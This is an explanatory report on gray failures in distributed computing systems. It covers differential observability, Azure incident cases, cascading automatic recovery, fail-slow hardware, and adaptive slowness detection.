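# Gray Failures and Differential Observability in Large Computing Systems

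## What is a gray failure?

A gray failure is a fault that at least one user of a computing system notices while the system's own monitoring shows it as healthy. Monitoring triggers repairs, so a fault it misses can persist until a customer complains or the damage spreads. Engineers had used the term loosely for some time before Huang, Guo and colleagues defined it in *Gray Failure* (2017). Their short workshop paper draws on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud service and assumes some knowledge of how such services keep running.

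### How a cloud service stays up

An online file store or a search engine looks like a single machine to the person using it, but it runs on thousands of servers and the disks, network switches and programs they depend on. At that scale, something is always broken. If a system has ten thousand reliable disks that each fail once in ten years on average, two or three will fail on a typical day. Here, "component" means any part that can fail on its own, from a disk or a process to a whole service.

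Designers cope with failures by keeping replicas, which are copies of the same data or program on machines that fail independently. The replicas have to agree on the order of changes, or a customer could withdraw the same money from two copies of one account. In a common arrangement, one replica, the leader, accepts each change and passes it to the others, its followers. The change counts once a quorum of replicas has confirmed it. A quorum is usually a majority, because any two majorities of a group share at least one member. Every later decision therefore involves a replica that holds the earlier one. With 2k + 1 copies, k can fail and the remaining k + 1 still form a majority, so five copies survive two failures. Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984) used this count to protect stored data against faulty processors.

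If the leader fails, the system must detect the failure so that a follower can take over. Systems usually do this with heartbeats, short messages that a component sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, a technical report from the computer maker Tandem, recommended that each module send a periodic "I AM ALIVE" message and that spare modules take over within seconds. A timeout is a set period after which, if no heartbeat or reply has arrived, the waiting side treats the component as failed. A program whose request has timed out will often retry it, or send it again, which works if the problem has passed or if another replica answers.

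An observer, also called a failure detector, collects heartbeats and other signs and judges whether a component is healthy. A reactor acts on that judgement, for example by restarting a process, promoting a follower or rerouting traffic.

Gray's report also contains the formula that shows why detection matters so much. Availability, the share of time for which a system works, is

MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR),

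where MTBF is the mean time between failures and MTTR the mean time to repair. A system that fails every two weeks and takes ninety minutes to come back is available 99.6% of the time. A spare component leaves the first quantity alone for each part and shrinks the second, since the repair that users experience is only the time the spare needs to take over. That time includes detection. If the observer misses the fault, the spare sits idle and the repair time runs on.

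### The assumption that broken parts stop

These methods work best if components are fail-stop, meaning that they either work correctly or stop, so others can detect a failure from their silence. Schneider's strict definition for processors requires that a faulty processor halt instead of taking an erroneous step that others could see, that every other processor can detect that it has halted, and that part of its storage survives for the others to read. Gray required much the same of his modules, which he called fail-fast.

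Schneider did not think real machines behaved this way, and wrote that most processors are not even good approximations. He proposed building an approximation from k + 1 processors that run the same program. A group of storage processes compares what they write, and the first disagreement halts all the processors. This works for up to k failures but no more, because enough failures can disable all the error checking in any finite amount of hardware.

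He also warned that unless processors' clocks agree, timeouts may lead two of them to different conclusions about whether a third has halted, which can be disastrous if it is still running. If messages can take arbitrarily long, this problem cannot be solved, because a machine that has not replied may be either slow or dead. Conflicting conclusions about the same component were therefore a known hazard long before 2017. In a gray failure, the party responsible for repair is the one that reaches the wrong conclusion.

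### The model and its four cases

Huang and colleagues describe a system that provides a service and a set of "apps" that use it. This report calls the apps users, because an app can be a customer's program, a person or an operator. The observer and the reactor are part of the system, and the users are outside it. These are roles, not particular machines. One program can be both observer and reactor, and one system can be a user of another, as a storage service uses the network that carries its data.

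The observer judges a component's health by sending probes or receiving reports, while users judge it by whatever matters to them, such as how long a query takes or whether a remote disk accepts a write. Huang and colleagues use the term differential observability for situations where different parties see the health of the same component differently. Comparing the user's verdict with the observer's gives four cases.

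| User's verdict | Observer's verdict | State | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Healthy | Sound, or a latent fault too small to matter yet | None needed |
| Unhealthy | Healthy | Gray failure | Users suffer and the reactor does nothing |
| Healthy | Unhealthy | A fault caught early, or a false alarm | The reactor repairs before users notice, or acts needlessly |
| Unhealthy | Unhealthy | Open failure, including every crash | The reactor begins repair |

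A system experiences gray failure when the observer sees it as healthy (S is good) but at least one app i sees it as unhealthy (A<sub>i</sub> is bad). Only one row of the table meets this definition. The table applies to one app at a time, so different apps can be in different rows at the same moment.

*Gray failures*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, gives an example of an average hiding one application's slowdown. Three applications share a service and see average response times of 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds. The service monitors the overall average, 53 milliseconds, and starts its repair mechanism if that passes 60. Then the first application's average rises to 70 while the other two stay the same. The overall average rises to just under 60, so the repair mechanism doesn't start. But the service is now 40% slower for the first application, which may be enough to trigger that application's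 timeouts.

In one example from the 2017 paper, a server runs two threads (strands of execution within one program), one to answer requests and the other to send heartbeats. A bug leaves the request thread stuck while the heartbeat thread keeps running, so the observer still records the server as alive although no client can use it. Using one thread for both jobs would avoid this gray failure, because a stuck server would also stop sending heartbeats, but it can cause false alarms. *The Case for Limping-Hardware Tolerant Clouds* (Do and Gunawi, 2013) reviewed bug reports from several large open-source systems and found that where one thread did several jobs, a slow disk could delay the heartbeats, and slow storage or a slow link could get a working machine declared dead.

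The other case is a network link that runs at a small fraction of its normal bandwidth. The link passes a connectivity test, which only sends a small message and waits for a reply, but it is close to useless for an application that needs to move a large file. Do and Gunawi worked out how slow a link could get in HDFS, a file system that spreads data over many machines. HDFS sent data in 64-kilobyte packets and switched to another machine only after 60 seconds without any response to a packet. A link that delivered one packet a minute, or about one kilobyte per second, therefore never triggered the switch. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of what a one-gigabit link should carry.

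### Why slowness does not define the term

*Gray Failure* rejects definitions of gray failure based on symptoms, though many people would describe it that way. The slides that Huang and colleagues showed with the paper list several such definitions: a performance issue, an intermittent bug, a system that fails slowly, and a growing number of temporary errors that reduces capacity. The paper argues that none of these symptoms captures what matters.

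The table shows why. A disk that runs at a tenth of its speed is in open failure if the observer measures speed, and the reactor can replace it. The same disk is in gray failure if the observer checks only whether it responds. A gray failure need not be slow or intermittent. The server with the stuck request thread does no useful work at all, and it is also in gray failure. The term describes a mismatch between what the observer reports and what applications experience, so engineers can end a gray failure by improving the observer, even before they repair the faulty part.

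One of the answers on the slides comes closer. It defines a gray failure as a problem that some people consider a failure and others do not, such as 2% packet loss. This is too broad, because two users may disagree about a service whose observer has already reported a failure, and that is not a gray failure. In a gray failure, the observer has to be the one that detects no failure.

Not everyone follows the 2017 definition. *A model of actors and grey failures* (2022), a mathematical treatment of message-passing programs, classifies grey failures by symptom as transient faults, partial faults or slowdowns, and treats the difference in perception as something that may accompany them. This suits a model used to inject faults and study how a program recovers, because transience and delay are easy to express as rules. It is less useful to an operator who needs to know whether repair will start.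 Even the 2017 slides mix the two approaches. They place gray failure midway between fail-stop faults and Byzantine faults, in which a component may do anything, including giving different parties different information. That scale classifies faults by component behaviour, but the formal definition doesn't restrict behaviour, so a component that gives false answers is also in gray failure if a user detects the problem and the observer does not.

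Both columns of the table record what observers conclude about the component, not its true state, and *Gray Failure* treats the row in which nobody observes a problem as no failure. If a service returns a wrong figure and the customer accepts it as right, the service falls in the same row as a healthy one, and it becomes a gray failure only when somebody checks the figure.

### From latent fault to complete failure

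Gray failures often develop gradually. Huang and colleagues describe a typical course in three stages, with the memory leak as the standard example. A program with a memory leak fails to release some of the memory it uses. For days or weeks this has no visible effect, because the machine has memory to spare. At this stage the fault is latent: the failure detector reports no problem, and applications run normally.

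As free memory runs short, the machine begins to move data back and forth between memory and disk, and users see requests slow down or time out. A heartbeat needs almost no memory, so it may still go out on time, and as long as it does, the observer reports no failure. This mismatch between what users experience and what the observer reports is the gray stage. Finally the process runs out of memory and crashes, the heartbeats stop, and the observer detects the failure too. By then, as Huang and colleagues point out, the gray failure has become a complete one.

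Restarting the process clears its memory but leaves the bug in place, so the sequence can begin again. The paper notes that systems with intermittent faults go through the stages repeatedly, and AWS describes events that change from gray to detected and later back to gray until someone removes the root cause. Trying to catch every latent fault before it causes harm would raise many false alarms, because most latent faults never harm anyone.

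### Blind observers and partial views

The 2017 paper distinguishes two kinds of gray failure based on why an observer misses the fault. A gray failure is extrinsic if the observer does its job poorly, so a better observer would avoid it. It is intrinsic if each component has only a partial view of the system, so detecting the fault requires combining several views.

The stuck request thread looks extrinsic, because an observer that occasionally sent a real request, instead of waiting for heartbeats, would find the fault at once. A scenario from the AWS guide is closer to the intrinsic kind, although AWS does not use the word. Servers in three zones of a region all use one database, and a network fault between two of the zones causes some database connections from one zone to fail. The servers pass their status checks, the load balancer that distributes traffic marks them healthy, and the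 database service reports a healthy database. Each of these results is correct for the part being checked, but the fault is in the network between the parts, so only the application detects it when it tries to connect to the database.

Random packet loss inside a large network is even harder to locate. A user can tell that packets are disappearing but not which of many switches is dropping them, and the switches next to the faulty one detect no problem. Huang and colleagues propose probing the network from many machines and using statistics to infer which switch is at fault. Panorama, a later monitoring system, applies a related idea by collecting evidence of failures from components that depend on one another.

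The distinction is useful but undeveloped. The paper makes it in two parenthetical remarks and reports that many of the cases investigated were intrinsic, but gives no numbers. The border is also blurred, since an observer that gathers reports from every component is just a better observer. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on faults in data-centre networks, goes much further and argues that failure detection cannot be solved at the detection layer, because different parts of a system hold different information and cannot synchronise it within a fixed time. This is a fair point about intrinsic cases, but it does not apply to one of the paper's own examples, a machine that answers pings and reports a normal status while one of its processor cores is faulty, because a test of each core could find that fault.

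Huang and colleagues advise operators to replace the simple heartbeat with many measurements, as a doctor takes temperature and blood pressure as well as pulse. In *Gray Failures*, a review on The Paper Trail, a practitioner responds that operators already collect plenty of measurements from every machine but lack a good way to decide which combinations mean "failing". Even choosing the right alarm level for processor load is difficult. If this is right, many extrinsic gray failures will persist despite better monitoring tools, because operators already have the evidence but no rule for interpreting it.

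### Earlier names, and a claim without a count

The same reviewer calls gray failure a good name for an old phenomenon, and earlier work supports this. Gray's Tandem report, whose 1986 conference version the 2017 paper cites, introduced many readers to the Heisenbug, a software fault that seems to disappear when someone tries to study it. (The term gray failure refers to the colour, not to Gray.) Gray conjectured that most faults left in well-tested software are Heisenbugs, so restarting and retrying will usually succeed. But his remedy requires a process to detect its own fault and stop, and a gray failure gives no such signal.

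Two later terms describe slow components. "Fail-Stutter Fault Tolerance", which Remzi and Andrea Arpaci-Dusseau presented at a 2001 workshop (IEEE, 2001), extends the fail-stop model to include components that work correctly but unexpectedly slowly. "Limping hardware" is Do and Gunawi's term for equipment that performs far below its specification. Both terms describe the condition of the component, to which Huang and colleagues added an observer whose verdict differs from the user's.

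Their paper also states that gray failure "is behind most cloud incidents", citing first-hand experience with production systems. The slides limit the claim to most of the service incidents they had seen in Azure. Neither gives a count or a rule for classifying incidents. In the talk *Gray Failure*, Li and Huang (2024) again attributed the major breakdowns to subtle faults, citing experience in Azure. Others have since repeated the claim without mentioning that it rests on experience at Azure. For example, *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in software that runs AI agents, cites the 2017 paper for the statement that gray failure is the mode behind most cloud incidents.

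The claim is still plausible, partly because automatic recovery handles ordinary crashes successfully every day, according to the 2017 slides. Faults that the observer catches rarely become incidents that engineers have to investigate, so the faults it misses will make up a large share of the incidents that remain. Gray failures could so account for most incidents at Azure and still be a small fraction of all the faults there.

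## Why does redundancy not protect against gray failure?

In a gray failure the spares go unused because the observer has reported no fault for the reactor to act on. Huang and colleagues argue that redundancy and automatic recovery can even make matters worse, and they support this with four cases they chose from the incidents of a single provider, Azure. They give no dates, durations or number of affected customers. The cases explain how recovery can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

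### A switch that drops packets without reporting it

Large data centres connect their servers through layers of switches, with core switches at the top. In the usual layout, called a Clos network, any of several core switches can carry a packet between two distant servers. If one of them crashes, its neighbours detect that it has stopped responding, and the routing protocol sends packets through the others. Each additional core switch therefore makes the network safer against crashes.

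A switch that silently drops some packets at random defeats this arrangement. Its neighbours are the observer and the routing protocol is the reactor. The neighbours check whether the switch is up, which it is, so the protocol keeps sending it traffic. Users see glitches and delays because a sender usually has to wait before it detects a lost packet and resends it.

How much this matters depends on the user. A simple web server that exchanges one message with another machine will rarely meet the bad switch. A search engine works differently: its front-end server splits each request into many smaller ones, sends them to m back-end servers and waits for almost all of them to answer. Suppose that there are n core switches and that each back-end request crosses one of them, picked at random. The chance that a single back-end request misses a given switch is (n − 1)/n. The chance that all m miss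 it is that fraction multiplied by itself m times, so the chance that at least one crosses it is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)<sup>m</sup>.

With 16 core switches, this probability is about 6% for a single back-end request, 48% for ten and 96% for fifty. Huang and colleagues conclude that one bad core switch will delay nearly every request of this kind.

Adding switches also raises the chance that at least one is bad. If each switch independently has probability p of being in a state where it silently drops packets, the chance that at least one of n switches is in that state is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. When p is 0.1%, that is 0.4% for four switches and 6.2% for 64. An operator who added switches to survive crashes would have made the search engine's delays more frequent. In the slides for the paper, Huang and colleagues limit this claim to workloads like the search engine's. A single round trip between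 two servers crosses one core switch in each direction, and each of those switches is bad with probability p whether the network has four or 64.

The argument has a gap even for the search engine, because a request that crosses a bad switch does not always lose a packet there. The table below covers a request to 50 back-end servers, with p again at 0.1%. It assumes that a bad switch drops 2% of packets and that each back-end request is a single packet, and it ignores replies.

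| Core switches | At least one switch is bad | The request crosses a bad switch | The request loses a packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.09% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.10% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 3.4% | 0.10% |

With 64 switches, the chance of crossing a bad one is well below 6.2%, since fifty back-end requests reach only about 35 different switches on average. The chance of losing a packet hardly changes, because a larger network is more likely to contain a bad switch but sends less of its traffic through it. Redundancy does harm here only if crossing the bad switch nearly always causes a delay, either because the switch drops a large share of packets or because each back-end request consists of many packets. With twenty packets per back-end request instead of one, a single bad switch among 16 would affect 65% of requests instead of 6%. Even in the mildest case, the extra switches don't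 provide the protection the operator bought them for.

### Spares that hide the loss of other spares

Huang and colleagues also warn that if a system masks a fault without detecting it, nobody replaces the failed part, and the number of failed parts can gradually grow until it exceeds what the system can tolerate.

*SuperBench* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes this process in the Azure clusters that train AI models, where switches have more upward links than they normally need. In a test on 24 machines, performance held up as long as at least half of the redundant links worked. When some switches had lost more than half, pairs of machines that exchanged data at the same time slowed down markedly, and full speed returned only after operators had restored every switch to at least half. To get a customer's job running again, an operator may replace just one link, which ends the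 incident but leaves the switch one broken link away from another incident.

In one cluster, the average time between a machine's first and second incidents was 719.4 hours, but after the twentieth incident the average time to the next was 151.7 hours. Xiong and colleagues interpret this as reliability declining under partial repairs. Some of the drop must come from their method of calculation, because the last average includes only machines that had at least 21 incidents, and those were probably the worst from the beginning. Their direct tests, which found 10.36% of machines defective over two years of use, are better evidence that spares conceal damage.

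*SuperBench* uses "gray failure" for any hidden degradation of this kind, but under the 2017 definition, the broken links are only a latent fault until a customer's job slows down.

### A virtual machine that only its host can reach

Cloud customers mostly rent virtual machines, simulated computers that share a physical server called the host. At Azure, a small program inside each virtual machine sends heartbeats to another program on the host, which forwards them to a remote compute manager. If the virtual machine crashes, the heartbeats stop and the manager has it rebooted.

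In the second case from the 2017 paper, virtual machines lost their connection to the outside network, for example because of a driver bug. Their heartbeats still reached the manager because they bypassed the broken path, passing from each virtual machine to its host inside the same physical server and then over the host's own connection. The manager therefore recorded the machines as healthy and took no action, while customers could not log in.

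Huang and colleagues plot one such incident, which began shortly after Azure had moved the virtual machine to another host. The network counters inside the machine dropped almost at once, but the compute manager did not collect them. The manager recorded the machine as unhealthy only at a few moments, each of which was a reboot that the customer had started to try to fix the problem. The record ends before the manager detected the underlying fault, so the plot does not show the full delay. The paper states that in such cases no recovery happens until a user reports the issue, so Azure's spare hosts could not help before then.

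### Recovery that spreads the fault

In the third case automatic recovery did act, and the damage grew with each action. Azure Storage keeps copies of data on many data servers, and a storage manager picks the servers for each write. One data server had almost run out of space, but a bug in the way servers reported their resources kept this from the manager, which went on sending it writes. The failure then developed as follows:

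1. A write arrived that the full server could not handle, and the server crashed.
2. The manager detected the crash and had the server rebooted.
3. The reboot freed no space, but the server was running again, so the manager recorded it as healthy and sent it more writes, and it crashed again.
4. After several rounds a failure detector classed the server as beyond repair, and the system took it out of service.
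5. The system now had less storage in total, and it had to make new copies of the data that the removed server had held. Other servers came under pressure and went through the same steps, until the failure had spread across the service.

The observer's view matched the users' view at each crash and differed again after each reboot. Each step would have been sensible for a server with a temporary software fault. But a reboot does not fix a full disk, and removing a server is safe only if the others have room for its data. Once the removals had begun, recovery added the load that brought down the next server, as happens in other self-sustaining overloads.

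The virtual machines' requests to read and write remote disks on this storage began to fail, and the compute service recorded a rise in these errors before the storage service detected its own problem. Huang and colleagues call this interval a window of opportunity, in which somebody could have prevented the cascade, but they do not give its length. The window would have been harder to recognize at the time than it is afterwards, since a network fault could have caused the same rise in errors.

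Automatic removal can do similar harm when an observer makes the opposite error and reports healthy parts as broken. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an example from October of that year. During the recovery from an earlier fault, the system that checks the health of AWS's network load balancers brought new servers into service before their network settings had reached them. Checks on working parts alternately failed and passed, so the system kept removing those parts and putting them back. This extra work slowed the checks, which triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. Connection errors began at 5:30 a.m., monitoring detected the problem at 6:52, and the errors stopped only after engineers switched off the automatic failover at 9:36.

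This was a false alarm that turned into a real failure, so it was not a gray failure. But the recovery had the same weakness as at Azure Storage, because the reactor removed capacity without regard to how much remained. AWS has since announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer may remove when health checks fail. *Deepview*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, reports an incident in which Azure's network already had a safeguard of this sort. Some switches wrongly detected errors on their links during maintenance, and an automatic service shut down most of the links between two layers of the network. The safeguard kept three links up, but these were too few for the traffic, which had risen at the same time, and some customers' virtual machines crashed.

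### Teams without evidence

The fourth case concerns the people who take over when automatic recovery has failed. At Azure, a virtual machine runs in one cluster and reaches its virtual disk in another over the network. If the disk does not respond within a time limit, two minutes by default, the host deliberately crashes the virtual machine to protect its data. The compute service then detects a crash, and its failure detector may attribute it to the compute software even if the fault lies in storage or the network, whose own monitors show nothing wrong.

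The crash is an open failure, since the customer and the compute service both detect it. The gray failure is one level down, in the storage or network that the compute service uses, so repairing the compute software leaves the fault in place. Huang and colleagues report that teams responsible for different parts of Azure blamed each other for such incidents because none had clear evidence of the cause.

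Zhang and colleagues found that, over one year at Azure, virtual machines that could not reach their disks accounted for 52% of virtual machine downtime, against 41% for software failures and 6% for hardware. Many of the underlying faults were probably ordinary crashes of a switch or a storage cluster rather than gray failures. Each team looked for the cause in its own measurements, with the compute team checking for missed heartbeats, the storage team for signs of overload, and the network team for delays and discarded packets. This often failed to identify the cause, because one fault can disturb many services, and several teams then find something abnormal at once. One large network incident set off 363 related incidents in other services, and teams passed the reports back and forth. Finding the source of a big incident commonly took tens of minutes and sometimes more than an hour. For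 gray failures it took from hours to tens of hours, because only some requests fail and the signal is weak.

In *Scouts*, Gao, Yaseen and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of sending incidents to the wrong team, using nine months of records from Azure's physical network team. Incidents that went through several teams took ten times as long to resolve, on average, as those that went straight to the right one, and the worst involved 11 teams. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because harder problems pass through more teams. But they also read 200 rerouted incidents in detail and found that in 122, at least one team had joined needlessly because the affected service depended on its component. Suspecting that team was reasonable, but ruling it out took time. In 28 of the 200, the cause was the customer's own configuration or workload, so the investigation could end only after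 the Azure teams had ruled themselves out one by one.

These records cover every kind of incident, and they come from the team that others suspect most often. Even so, Huang and colleagues still list a "blame game" between the owners of services and the owners of the hosts beneath them in their 2024 talk. Gao and colleagues estimate that perfect routing would cut the time to contain medium-severity incidents by 47.4% and minor ones by 32%, but the most severe by only 0.15%, because every team joins those from the start. A gray failure that affects a few customers is unlikely to bring in every team until it has spread.

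## How does one slow machine drag down a whole system?

When a machine crashes, the system stops giving it work, but a machine that has become a thousand times slower may still send its heartbeats on time. It then keeps its share of the work, and everything that waits for its answers slows down. Engineers call it a fail-slow fault when a component works correctly but far below its expected speed. The fault becomes a gray failure when the observer that checks the component's health does not measure speed.

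### What makes hardware slow

*Fail-Slow at Scale* (Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues, 2018) collects 101 reports of slow hardware from 12 companies, universities and national laboratories, whose clusters ranged from 100 machines to more than 10,000. Engineers wrote the reports in free text about incidents between 2000 and 2017 that were severe enough to remember well. Each institution reported a cause only once, however often it had occurred, so the collection shows what can go wrong but not how often.

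| Cause | SSD | Disk | Memory | Network | Processor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device errors and wear | 10 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 40 |
| Firmware bugs | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 20 |
| Environment, such as vibration or loose cables | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Temperature | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Power | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Configuration | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Unknown | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
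| All causes | 22 | 23 | 13 | 29 | 25 | 112 |

The causes add up to more than 101 because some reports name more than one. SSDs are drives that store data on flash chips, and firmware is the software built into a device. The cause lay outside the device in 39% of all entries and in 18 of the 25 processor entries. At one site, four machines shared two power supplies. When one supply failed, the other kept all four machines running, but their processors ran at half speed. The operators took days to find the reason because they had no information about the state of the power supplies.

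Gunawi and colleagues later extended the collection to 114 reports from 14 institutions in a journal version. Device errors are still the most common cause, and network equipment still has the most entries of any hardware type.

Slow hardware doesn't always stay slow. In 53 of the 100 cases that the 2018 paper sorts by both symptom and hardware type, the device stayed slow until somebody repaired it. In 18, its speed varied, for example with room temperature. In 17, the device stopped completely for short periods, often because it rebooted itself. One operator caused such stops by rocking in an office chair beside a storage cluster, because the rocking kept popping drives out of their slots. In the other 12, only part of the device was slow. One network lost 40% of its large packets and none of its small ones, so it would have passed any test that sent only a small message.

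### How hidden errors become slowness

Many of these faults began as rare errors that the device was built to hide. Bits in memory flip and packets arrive damaged, and the hardware or its driver repairs the data or tries again. The user gets the right answer slightly later. (Silent data corruption, in which hardware returns a wrong result without any error, is a different problem.)

If an operation normally takes time t, and a fraction q of operations need a repair that takes time c, the average time is t + qc. Suppose a read takes 0.1 milliseconds and a repair takes 10. With one error in a million reads, repairs add 0.01% to the average. With one error in ten, the average rises to 1.1 milliseconds, 11 times the normal figure, even though every read succeeds.

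Recovering from read errors in an SSD can multiply the number of reads. As a flash chip wears out, the usual voltage no longer reads a page of data correctly, and the controller retries with other voltages. Gunawi and colleagues saw up to four retries. If the page is still unreadable, the drive rebuilds it from the other pages in its group, and each of those may need retries too. If a group has 16 pages and each needs four retries, one requested read becomes 80.

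A drive reports a read as a success even when it had to correct errors. Devices often count the errors they correct, but operators' monitoring rarely collects those counts. Gunawi and colleagues therefore ask vendors to have devices raise an explicit error when the correction rate is far higher than expected.

### How the slowness spreads

The original fault may be in a different part from the one that slows down. In one report, a fan stopped and the other fans sped up to compensate. At full speed, they shook the machine so much that its disks slowed down. At another site, drives that reached 100 megabytes per second when tested in an office reached only 100 kilobytes per second in their racks, again because of faulty fans. The operators fixed this by putting vibration dampers on the drives' screws and replacing about a tenth of the fans.

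The slowness can then spread to healthy machines. In the best-known case, a network card in one machine slowed from 1 gigabit per second to 1 kilobit per second and stalled a cluster of 100 machines. Such a cluster runs each task in a slot, which is a reserved part of one machine. Tasks that exchanged data with the slow machine kept occupying their slots, mostly on healthy machines, until none were free for new jobs. An operator quoted in the slides for *Fail-slow at Scale* recalled that the cluster "began to crawl at a snail's pace".

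A simple model shows why one machine in a hundred is enough. Suppose that a fraction f of all tasks need the slow machine and that these tasks take s times as long as usual. On average, a task then occupies its slot for 1 − f + fs times the normal period, so a fully loaded cluster completes work at

1 / (1 − f + fs)

of its normal rate. With f at 1% and s at 1,000, the rate falls to 9%. With s at a million, it falls to a hundredth of a percent. If the machine had crashed, the system would have moved its tasks elsewhere and lost about 1% of its capacity.

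Do, Hao and colleagues (2013), in *Limplock*, named the state in which a system runs at the speed of a failing part instead of switching to healthy ones. They tested five widely used systems, including Hadoop, which runs large data-processing jobs, and its file system, HDFS. In one test, a Hadoop cluster running a workload from Facebook slowed from 172 jobs an hour to one. Luu, in *Slowlock*, finds this surprising because Hadoop is supposed to keep individual slow tasks from holding up a job. The tests were deliberately severe. In one, the HDFS master's disk ran a thousand times slower than normal. The workloads were often artificial, such as creating thousands of empty files.

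Yoo, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Fail-slow fault tolerance needs programming support* that three replicated databases, MongoDB, TiDB and RethinkDB, could not be relied on to tolerate one slow follower, even though a leader that needs only a quorum should be able to ignore it. They ran each database with three replicas and slowed one follower, for example by limiting it to 5% of a processor or adding 400 milliseconds to every network message.

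One reason is that programmers separate the code that handles replication from the code that sends messages. The replication code needs only two replies out of three, but the messaging code does not account for this, so it stores every message for the slow follower and its backlog keeps growing. According to Luu, a similar queue in ZooKeeper, a service that other systems use to coordinate their work, can use up the leader's memory. Yoo and colleagues wrote a library in which the program waits for any majority of a group of replies instead of for each reply in turn. With it, a slow follower changed throughput and response times by no more than 5%.

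Locks can also spread a slowdown, because threads that need a lock must wait until the thread holding it has finished. *Understanding and Detecting Fail-Slow Hardware Failure Bugs in Cloud Systems* (Dong, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied 48 failures in the bug records of five open-source systems. All of them involved a slow operation that held a lock or ran under a timeout, and in 43 a single slow device was enough to cause the failure.

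In a ZooKeeper case, the leader was copying data to a new follower through a slow network card and held a lock while it did so. Every write had to wait for the lock. Heartbeats did not need it, so they continued and the followers did not replace the leader. Reads continued, writes stopped, and engineers at PagerDuty needed five months to find the cause. If the card had failed completely, the heartbeats would have stopped and the followers would have elected a new leader.

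Timeouts can also lead a system to exclude the wrong machine. In HDFS, a server stuck on its slow disk stopped passing data to the next server in the chain. The second server timed out, the first reported it as faulty, and the client stopped using the healthy second server.

Dong and colleagues found their cases by searching for phrases such as "slow disk", so they missed failures that nobody had traced to slow hardware. The pattern was still specific enough to guide a testing tool called Sieve. The tool searches a program for disk and network operations that hold locks or run under timeouts, and delays one of them in each test. It found six previously unknown bugs in ZooKeeper, HDFS and the message system Kafka, and the developers have confirmed two of them.

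### How little delay is enough

The 2013 tests used an extreme slowdown. In *One-Size-Fits-None* (2025), Lu, Lu and colleagues measured the effect of milder ones on six systems: the databases Cassandra, HBase and CockroachDB, the file system HDFS, Kafka, and etcd, a small store for settings that other programs share. They ran clusters of three to six machines under heavy load for 30 seconds, then slowed the network or file system of one machine. Network delays ranged from 0.1 milliseconds to one second, packet loss from 1% to 70%, and file-system delays from one millisecond to one second. They repeated each experiment 50 times and recorded how far throughput fell.

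A network delay of one millisecond reduced the throughput of Cassandra, HBase and Kafka by more than 25%, and a delay of 10 milliseconds reduced it by about 70% or more. CockroachDB and etcd lost more than 25% of their throughput only when the delay reached about 100 milliseconds. An alarm threshold that works for one system can therefore be useless for another on the same network.

Nearly all the systems had what Lu and colleagues call a danger zone, a range of delays within which throughput loss rises from 10% to 50%. These zones are narrow. For Cassandra under a write workload, it runs from 0.1 to 1 millisecond, so a monitor that can't measure fractions of a millisecond gives no early warning. The zones also shift with the workload. A delay of 10 milliseconds reduced etcd's throughput by 85% when clients only read data and by 15% when they only wrote it.

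Adding processor cores made the losses worse. Under a 10-millisecond delay, etcd lost 7% of its throughput with one core per machine, 26% with two and 72% with five. A request already took about 74 milliseconds with one core, so the delay made little difference, but with five cores it took only about 10 milliseconds, and the delay roughly doubled that.

A milder fault can do more harm than a severe one when only the severe fault triggers a repair. If an etcd leader loses 10% of its packets, enough heartbeats still get through for the followers to keep it as leader, and the whole cluster slows to its pace. If it loses 70%, the heartbeats fail, a healthy follower takes over within seconds, and throughput recovers. In a ten-machine CockroachDB cluster that served only reads, a file-system delay of 100 milliseconds cut throughput by 82%, while a delay of one second cut it by 34%.

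Slow followers caused similar problems in etcd. Clients reach the cluster through a balancer, which keeps using one server as long as it responds to a simple ping. If that server was mildly slow, the balancer kept using it even though two healthy servers had spare capacity. Under packet loss, a slow follower reduced throughput by 45% on average, and a slow leader reduced it by 31%. A crashed follower in a cluster of three should reduce throughput by at most a third.

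These tests used artificial, steady faults, and larger clusters were affected less. With a 10-millisecond delay on the leader and a mix of reads and writes, etcd lost 19% of its throughput on three machines, 9% on ten and 7% on twenty. The larger clusters still had narrow danger zones, and some milder faults still did more harm than more severe ones.

### Fixed limits and an adaptive one

All six systems judged slowness by fixed limits. HBase, for example, records each write in a log and treats a transfer of that log to disk as slow if it takes more than 100 milliseconds. If more than 100 transfers in a minute are slow, or one takes over 10 seconds, HBase starts a new log on other machines, which may avoid the slow one. When Lu and colleagues added a one-second network delay for a minute, HBase's throughput fell by over 98%, but it recorded only 32 slow transfers, too few to trigger a new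 log. A badly slowed system completes fewer operations, so a limit based on the number of slow ones becomes harder to reach as the fault gets worse.

The same effect distorts a popular measure of speed, the 99th percentile of response times, which is the time within which 99% of requests finish. In one run, the system was slow for 90 seconds out of 100, but those 90 seconds produced only 900 measurements, while the ten normal seconds produced 300,000. Because slow requests made up only 0.3% of the measurements, the 99th percentile looked normal.

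Careful tuning did not solve the problem. Lu and colleagues tried 7,776 combinations of settings for HBase, which took 540 machine hours, and reduced the loss under a 100-millisecond delay from 98% to 27%. When they changed the workload, the tuned system failed outright at least once in 11 of 18 settings.

Their alternative, a library called ADR, adjusts the limit to the system's recent behaviour. ADR monitors a value the program already measures, such as the time taken to write the log. It sets the limit at the 99th percentile of recent values and tracks how often new values arrive. If they arrive more often than before, ADR treats this as a growing workload and restarts its record. If they arrive less often and most recent ones are over the limit, it treats the component as slow and triggers the program's existing remedy. If they arrive less often but most are within the limit, it treats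 this as a lighter workload.

With a 100-millisecond delay, ADR reduced HBase's loss from 97% to 32%. The best fixed limit Lu and colleagues tried reduced it to 37%, so ADR's main advantage is that nobody has to know the size of the delay in advance. ADR detected faults in about a second and reduced throughput by 2.8% on average. It didn't help HBase with read-only workloads because it monitored only values related to writing. It can also miss a fault that begins at start-up or at the same time as a workload change, and developers must know which values to monitor.

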